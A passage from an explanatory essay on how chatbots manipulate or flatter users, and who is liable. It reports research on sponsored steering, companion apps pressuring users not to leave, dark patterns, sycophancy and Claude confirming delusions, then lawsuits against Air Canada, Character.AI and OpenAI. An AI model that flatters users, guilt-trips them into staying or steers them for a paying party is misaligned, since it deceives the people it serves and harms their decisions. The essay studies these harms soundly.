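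This result is far better than the label's in the book experiment, and the explanations may be the reason. But DISARM's users had more reason to resist, because it exposed aims that were bad for them, whereas the sponsored books were as good as any others. The DISARM experiment also tested stated beliefs rather than choices, and people who have just read several times that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

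The greatest practical difficulty is that DISARM relied on the chatbot to record which tactic and aim it was going to use before each reply. The interface displayed that plan and didn't detect tactics itself. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance. A company that hides a sales instruction is unlikely to publish its chatbot's plans, and if the chatbot picked up a tactic in training, there may be no plan to publish.

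The experiment also didn't include a harmless chatbot, so we can't tell whether people would have resisted good advice just as firmly if it carried the same tags. Any real detector will make mistakes, and if one put an "emotional pressure" tag on a reply urging Omar to call his doctor, the warning could do more harm than the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

Disclosure can even make people follow bad advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Part of that pressure may come from not wanting to seem suspicious of a human adviser. People may care less about offending a chatbot, but the experiments with DISARM and the book labels weren't designed to test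 this.

### Better labels or a ban on paid steering

None of these protections is good enough to rely on by itself. Labeling an advertisement beside the answer works only if the company keeps money from influencing the answer, which users can't verify. When the persuasion is in the conversation itself, a label shows who paid but seems to leave most of the effect in place. Asking for a comparison table can remove the effect if the user thinks to do so and the assistant fills in the table honestly. Explaining each tactic seems more effective, but nobody can yet do it reliably without the chatbot's cooperation.

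Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures, including a requirement to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims. Such a rule would in effect ban paid steering but still allow labelled advertisements beside the answer. It would require little change from OpenAI if the company is keeping its promise, and it would give somebody outside the company a reason to check. The rule would be harder to apply to Dana's shop, where no sponsor paid for the line about the $230 pair. The shop earns more on that pair, and every shop has products it would rather sell.

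The shop experiment proposed earlier compares a hidden instruction with none. Adding two groups could show whether better labels would make a ban unnecessary. Both new groups would get an assistant with the same instruction to favour the $230 pair of headphones. One assistant would label the pair "Promoted", and the other would say in the conversation, "The shop earns more on this pair and has told me to recommend it." The shop wouldn't need a detector to disclose this, because it knows what it told the assistant. A week after the sale, the shop would tell buyers about the instruction and offer a free exchange for either of the other pairs.

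Suppose 20% of customers buy the $230 pair from the neutral assistant and 30% buy it from the one with the hidden instruction. If the plain statement brings sales to within two percentage points of 20%, and those buyers ask for exchanges no more often than the neutral assistant's customers, better labels are enough. If sales stay near 30% and many buyers want to exchange, disclosure has failed and the case for a ban is strong.

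Sales might also stay near 30% while hardly anyone asks for an exchange. People who care mainly about harm could then accept the practice as long as the shop discloses it. Those who agree with Renzo could still object to how the assistant won the sale, and more data would not change their minds. For payday loans, waiting for such a trial would be wrong, because a borrower may be in serious trouble before anyone can offer an exchange.

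## Whether chatbots in use already pressure and flatter people

In most experiments so far, chatbots steered people because researchers had told them to. These experiments show what a company could do with a chatbot, but not how chatbots already in use behave. Some researchers have therefore tested commercial products as a customer would, and others have examined records of real conversations.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

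Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most sell subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Users sometimes say goodbye before leaving, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, one of the oldest chatbots, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

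The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, chatting with a companion for four exchanges before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two members of the team judged which were emotionally manipulative.

Five of the six apps produced such replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

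De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common, in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user hadn't seen yet (16%). In 13% the chatbot used the language of physical restraint, for example describing itself grabbing the user's arm. In 3% it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. These percentages cover only the manipulative replies, so across the five apps about 8% of all goodbyes would have drawn a reply implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

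No real person was trying to leave in this test, so the researchers ran another experiment to see whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie, then told them to send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies adapted from the apps. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

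| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "One more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Hurt feelings | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement "by up to 14x". That figure compares the number of messages people sent with the number they sent after a neutral goodbye, which was close to zero. The strongest tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. If it worked just as well every night, that would add up to about eight hours a year, but nobody has tested whether it keeps working.

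The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, while the other replies made some of them angry. Angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" after Jessie grabbed them by the arm.

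The tactic that kept people longest, always having one more thing to say, was also the one they minded least. A company whose app claims to be heartbroken may lose customers, so it has a reason to stop. Always having one more thing to say doesn't seem to drive customers away, and complaints are unlikely to bring it to light. The tactic was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship with the user.

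### Looking for dark patterns in other chatbots

General assistants such as ChatGPT also have features that keep people talking. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which classifies 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots. The researchers started from hundreds of existing lists covering websites, games and other technology. They removed the patterns that didn't fit chatbots, worked out how the rest might appear, and looked for examples in current products. The patterns fall into five groups: exploiting data, misleading users, prolonging use, faking emotional connection and pushing people to spend.

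ChatGPT, for example, shows some users a message after a long session suggesting a break. The option to continue is a large black button marked "Keep chatting", while the option to stop is a line of small text, "This was helpful", which doesn't look like a button or mention leaving. When a tester told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, the chatbot promised not to "tell a soul", although company staff may read chats. ChatGPT has also ended answers by hinting at something it could reveal if the user asked.

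These examples show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are. Joshi and colleagues often rely on a single test conversation, and they say they have no evidence for one of their 37 patterns, in which companies aim sales at users in distress. They also list some behaviour that many people would welcome. When a tester asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, as a shop assistant would, and Joshi and colleagues classify this as a way of extracting personal data.

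Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had tried to measure such patterns a year earlier in *DarkBench*. They wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's own brand, fostering false friendship, sycophancy, posing as a human, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it ("sneaking"). They put the prompts to 14 models and had three of them judge all the answers, including their own. On average, 48% of the answers showed the behaviour the prompt was designed to draw out, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

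These figures are now mainly of historical interest because all 14 models are out of date. Even when the models were current, the figures didn't estimate what ordinary users saw, because the prompts invited bad behaviour and Kran and colleagues tested the models without the system prompts that companies add to their products. A count of answers also can't establish the paper's conclusion that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", since the text a model was trained on could also lead it to favour its maker.

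### How flattery arises without anyone ordering it

Training on people's ratings can make a chatbot flatter them even if nobody intends it. Suppose people who ask whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding rate a comforting answer slightly higher than one telling them to apologise. After many thousands of such comparisons, the model may learn to agree with people in general, even when they are wrong.

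The best-documented case is the April 2025 ChatGPT update described earlier, which OpenAI trained using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said the flattery was a mistake, and its quick withdrawal of the update is consistent with that.

More recent work suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns from vast amounts of text, then learns to imitate example conversations selected by the developer, and finally learns from people's preferences between answers. The researchers ran three tests of sycophancy on each copy. After training on the example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised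 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

One of the models, OLMo 3, gave socially flattering answers 53% of the time after the first stage, 84% after the example conversations and 88% after the preference training. Because developers choose the examples, Yang and colleagues think that developers are more responsible for the flattery, and that users' tastes contribute less to it, than the usual explanation implies. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's experience, because none of the three models learned from the clicks of millions of users, and a company can still make a mildly flattering model much worse by adding such a signal. If other chatbots wrote some of the example conversations, people's ratings may also have shaped those examples indirectly.

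It also matters whose preferences a developer collects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Paid raters from five countries, recruited by another project to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

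A developer can also produce flattery by asking for something that sounds harmless. Many companies now have a language model grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small model with graders that rewarded values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and compared them with versions whose graders gave those values less weight. The versions rewarded for those values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause trouble. But it suggests that a wellness company that only wanted a kind chatbot could end up with one that congratulates Omar on stopping his medication.

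### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models take the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. Reddit users' moral judgments can be mistaken. However, the models also endorsed the user's behaviour in 47% of their answers to statements describing lies, irresponsible acts and other possible harms.

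Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half talked to a version that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version adjusted not to flatter. After eight rounds, those with the flattering version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the difference.

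People rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery.

A larger experiment gives reasons to doubt both the harm and the incentive. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments, deciding how much to give a stranger or judging a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and others after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

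The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's first inclination, offering 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't push them apart.

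This is probably because even a flattering adviser passes on some information. A person inclined to put everything into shares may hear mostly encouragement, but also one fact about risk that they hadn't considered. Regular users may also have learned to discount the praise. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than those who used it less.

The two experiments are more compatible than they seem. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with an unflattering one, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, flattering chatbot with no chatbot. Both results could be true if advice helps but flattery makes it help less. The subject probably matters too. Someone who has fallen out with a sister has more pride at stake in being right than someone dividing imaginary investments, and a chatbot given only one side of the story has few facts to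 offer.

Their findings about what users want are also compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so people may like the present amount of flattery but not want more. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people tend to like a chatbot's excitement about what they tell it, but not obsequiousness. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones. If companies were competing to flatter users, the newer models should have been more sycophantic.

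### What a million and a half conversations contain

Experiments last minutes and mostly involve people who are well, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use. It covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries and counts. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic.

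The study defines "disempowerment" as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion, ruled on who was right in a relationship, or wrote every message a user sent to a partner.

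Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

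Claude distorted users' beliefs far more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by making things up, which was rare. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In the worst conversations, users treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives or the authorities were watching them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In these records the user usually brought the suspicion and kept returning to have it confirmed, whereas the companion chatbot that turned Leo against his sister started the suspicion itself.

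The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users regretted acting on Claude's advice or sending a message it had drafted, and some of them wrote "It wasn't me."

Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had taken up a false belief. The share fell well below average only when people had acted and regretted it. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward some of the most misleading replies, which is how OpenAI got into trouble. Anthropic's own training seems to avoid the worst of this. When the researchers used Anthropic's model of human preferences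 to choose among possible replies, the frequency of disempowering replies changed little.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer versions of Claude may have behaved differently, or people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with it. People may also have stopped sending ratings about plain errors as chatbots made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

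Conversation logs have limits that a larger sample would not remove. A log ends when the user closes the window, so the researchers learned that someone regretted a message only if that person came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. The researchers read each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over months. They also can't know what a user would have done without Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship might otherwise have sent a worse one, or stayed with a violent partner. The figures also come from one company's product, and the companies behind the apps with the worst record on farewells have published nothing comparable.

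### Deliberate design or a side effect of training

Some of the pressure is certainly deliberate. Joshi and colleagues describe how Replika rewards people for logging in every day and how it sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid subscription. Somebody had to build the login reward and the paywall. Sycophancy is far less deliberate. It appears in models from many companies, including open ones that earn nothing from a user's attention, and a company that made its chatbot more sycophantic would apparently annoy its customers.

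The cause of the farewells is harder to identify. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressure, but the other five companies may not have pressured theirs on purpose. Companies that profit from longer sessions have an obvious motive. But the novels and romantic messages that models learn from also contain plenty of clingy goodbyes, and some of the millions of user-written characters on Character.ai may have been written to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behaviour came from instructions, training or neither.

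For those who judge a tactic by its function, as Klenk does, the answer doesn't affect whether the user was manipulated. It does matter for blame, and the companies' excuse has become weaker. In 2024 a company might not have known how its characters responded when users said goodbye. Since De Freitas and colleagues published their figures in 2025, any of the five companies could have repeated the test in an afternoon, and Flourish had already shown that the problem was avoidable.

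The companies' own records could settle most of the remaining questions. The system prompts would show whether anyone wrote instructions about goodbyes. The training records would show whether the company rewarded replies that kept people in the app, and the results of its product tests would show what it knew. If a company tried a plain goodbye on some users, saw their sessions get shorter and went back to the clingy one, it chose the tactic for its effect, even if nobody there had devised it. If the clingy goodbyes instead began with a new model and nobody measured them, they were a side effect, and the company was at fault for not checking.

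Those records wouldn't show whether users are worse off. To find out, a company would have to give a random half of its users plain goodbyes for several months, then ask both halves how well they sleep, how often they see friends and whether they wish they used the app less. It could test flattery the same way, by giving one half a less agreeable version of the chatbot. Companies routinely run such tests to find out what keeps people using a product, so they would mainly need to change the questions they ask afterwards.

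## Who is liable when a chatbot misleads or harms its user

Courts can order a company to hand over its prompts, training records and test results, but few lawsuits over chatbots have reached that stage. The best-known ruling against a company over its chatbot's advice did not require any of this material.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications made after travel.

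The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The argument would probably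 have failed even if the chatbot had counted as an agent, since companies are usually liable for what their agents tell customers.

Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Moffatt v. Air Canada was an easy case. One company ran the website, set the policy and sold the tickets. Anyone who clicked the chatbot's link could see that its statement was false, and the tribunal could calculate the exact loss. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial.

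Dana would have a similar claim if the shop's assistant had falsely told her the $120 headphones were out of stock. The remark about serious careers wouldn't support a claim, because it contained no false statement about the headphones. If ChatGPT had invented the refund policy, Moffatt would have had to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to someone asking about another company's fares.

### What a claimant has to prove

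A lawsuit is much harder to win when the harm is illness or death. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Claimants in such cases usually rely on negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing a chatbot without testing it for a known fault. Product liability is often strict, meaning that a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. But in complaints about a product's design, American courts often ask whether a safer design was practical, which overlaps with much of the argument about reasonable care.

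Either way, the claimant must also prove causation. Omar had already stopped taking his medication when he told the wellness app about it. To win, he would have to show that he would have started again if the chatbot had told him to call his doctor instead of praising him. His hospital records can show that he became ill, but not that he would have gone back on the medication.

An experiment can show that a hidden hint raised sales without proving that it caused a particular purchase. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers would buy the $230 headphones anyway, and the hint raises that to 30%. If the hint put nobody off, it caused 10 of every 30 purchases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. Civil courts generally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. If these figures were the only evidence, all 30 buyers would lose in court, even though the hint caused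 10 of the purchases.

A buyer would therefore need evidence about herself, which chat records can provide because they show what she was thinking before and after each reply. If Dana had written that she was going to buy the $120 pair, then changed her mind right after the remark about her career, she would have a better case than someone who had only walked past a poster.

Causation is even harder to establish when another person does the harm. Victims of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and their relatives, allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his intentions and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a later request to dismiss three of the suits, OpenAI added that ChatGPT is not a product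 and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

In the United States, a claimant may also have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* quotes the makers of one chatbot as arguing that courts have consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, including claims that speech led a minor to suicide. If a chatbot's replies have the same protection as a novel or a song, a claimant could lose even with good evidence that the replies caused harm.

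### The case against Character.AI

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* made that argument. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the app had caused the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown deeply attached to its chatbots.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead, but she dismissed Alphabet from the case and rejected a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published by an app maker, stresses that allowing the other claims to proceed did not mean they were true. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are correct and asks whether they would be enough to win.

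She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". On product liability, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

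Free-speech advocates objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls it unfortunate to suggest that a chatbot's words might not be speech.

Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot writes, but less well for flattery. "I'm so proud of you" is an expression, but Omar could argue that it is a design defect because the chatbot wrote it as a result of how the developer trained it. The defendants could answer that every sentence a chatbot writes comes from its training, so his argument would treat all of its speech as product design.

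No court resolved this in Garcia's case. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and on 15 October Garcia dismissed her suit "with prejudice", which means she can't bring the same claims again. Moen lists three other family suits against Character.AI that ended the same way that month. The court record doesn't include the terms of Garcia's settlement or establish that the company caused her son's death.

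According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. But plaintiffs keep filing new suits. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other users, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Even a claimant who won might have trouble collecting the money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and is looking for a buyer, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It therefore matters whether claimants can also sue a richer investor or supplier, such as Google. Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing services to it did not make Google responsible for the harm. Conway let the claims against Google proceed, but the parties settled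 before the claimants had to prove them.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are instead suing OpenAI mainly under consumer-protection laws, which concern how a company treats the public in general.

| Who sued OpenAI | Filed in 2026 | Main legal theories | Rulings by 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices; negligence; product liability; fraudulent misrepresentation; public nuisance | The case belongs in state court |
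| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | State consumer-protection laws | None |
| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive trade practices; a state law on children's safety online | None |

The complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give false or dangerous answers. As an example, it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promising a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions so that users will trust it and keep talking, and that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida is suing Altman personally as well as the company.

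Consumer-protection law makes causation less of an obstacle. Under the Florida statute, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. The state therefore doesn't need to identify which ten of the thirty headphone buyers changed their minds because of the hint. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The total could depend heavily on whether violations are counted by advertisement, user or conversation. Florida's negligence claims still require proof that OpenAI's carelessness caused actual harm.

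The states' claims about advertising look like their strongest, because they concern what OpenAI told the public, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. The claim about pretended emotions is more closely related to manipulation, but it concerns ChatGPT's output, so OpenAI can raise the free-speech defence that Garcia's case left open.

The eight suits of 14 October make many of the same allegations. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent findings that ChatGPT is dangerous. Texas sued on 23 October. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk,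 one of Altman's main competitors. That is a reason to read the complaint carefully, but it doesn't make the allegations false.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. It also wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the company introduced a version for teenagers in August, so many of the incidents in the complaints may predate it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended.

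The only ruling so far in these cases decided which court should hear Florida's suit, not whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI had moved the suit to federal court, partly because the state's claim about children's data relies on a federal privacy law. In September the judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

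Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply before any trial. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. These orders would go far beyond compensating people who were harmed, because a state judge would in effect decide which models people everywhere could use.

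The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection nationally, is still gathering evidence. It ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about possible consumer-protection violations, according to "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (CBS News, October 2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (Axios, October 2026).

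A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has accused anyone of breaking the law. But the FTC could use it to get records that a claimant like Omar would struggle to obtain, including tests showing what a company knew about a fault before it released a model.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, while in America it is still an open question whether software is a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

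Omar could claim for hospital treatment and for medically recognised psychological harm. He could sue the company behind the wellness app and possibly the developer of its model, since makers of defective components are liable too. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Dana couldn't use it to recover the price of her headphones, and a European in Moffatt's position couldn't use it to recover an air fare. They would have to rely on other national laws.

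The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If Omar presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes that it exists, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

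These presumptions will probably help Omar more in proving the defect than in proving causation. He can't be expected to explain how a language model works, but the hardest question in his case, whether he would have gone back to his medication, has little to do with software.

A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The defence would be weak for harm caused by a chatbot's flattery, because developers have known about that problem for years.

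The directive also raises a version of the American argument about speech, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case, *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. Omar could answer that a newspaper merely carries a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produces the advice. His answer seems better, but the Court has not yet had to decide whether a chatbot's replies count as information in this sense.

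### Strict liability and useful advice

Supporters of strict liability point out that the company can inspect a model's training and test it on a million people, while users can't. The company can also insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers. And a court can order it to compensate Omar without deciding whether anyone was to blame, so he need not bear the loss himself if there is a responsibility gap.

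The main worry about making companies pay for harm is that they would refuse to give advice. A free chatbot might answer a million questions about medication, send a thousand people to a doctor sooner than they would have gone, and seriously harm five. If the company earns a cent per answer and must pay $1 million for each person harmed, it takes in $10,000 and pays out $5 million. It will probably stop answering, although its users as a group were better off with the answers, because it pays for the harm and earns almost nothing from the benefit. People who can't afford a doctor would lose the most, since the chatbot might have been their only source of advice.

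Under a fault rule, the company would pay only if it had been careless, so it could keep offering answers as long as it tested the chatbot properly. The rule's weakness is that Omar would have to find out what proper testing was and prove that the company hadn't done it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that early wins in existing suits, such as Garcia's, may give claimants false hope, but that lawsuits could also "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

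Strict liability is less likely to deter useful advice than it may first appear, because it doesn't make a company pay for every bad outcome. The claimant still has to prove a defect, and honest advice that turns out badly for one patient isn't necessarily defective. Companies can also remove hidden sales instructions, or goodbyes that pressure users to stay, without removing any useful advice. The best rule is probably strict liability for features like these and a fault rule for the content of honest advice, with companies required to disclose their tests. Flattery would be the difficult case, because training it out too crudely may make a chatbot needlessly cold or lead it to contradict users who are right.

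### Rulings that would settle the law

American courts most need an appeal ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, based on evidence from both sides about how the system produces its replies. If that output is protected as strongly as a novelist's work, most claims about what chatbots write will fail, and claimants will be able to sue only over matters such as advertising, age checks and data collection. The suits over the Florida State University shooting could produce such a ruling, since one victim's widow is already arguing that free speech can't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country.

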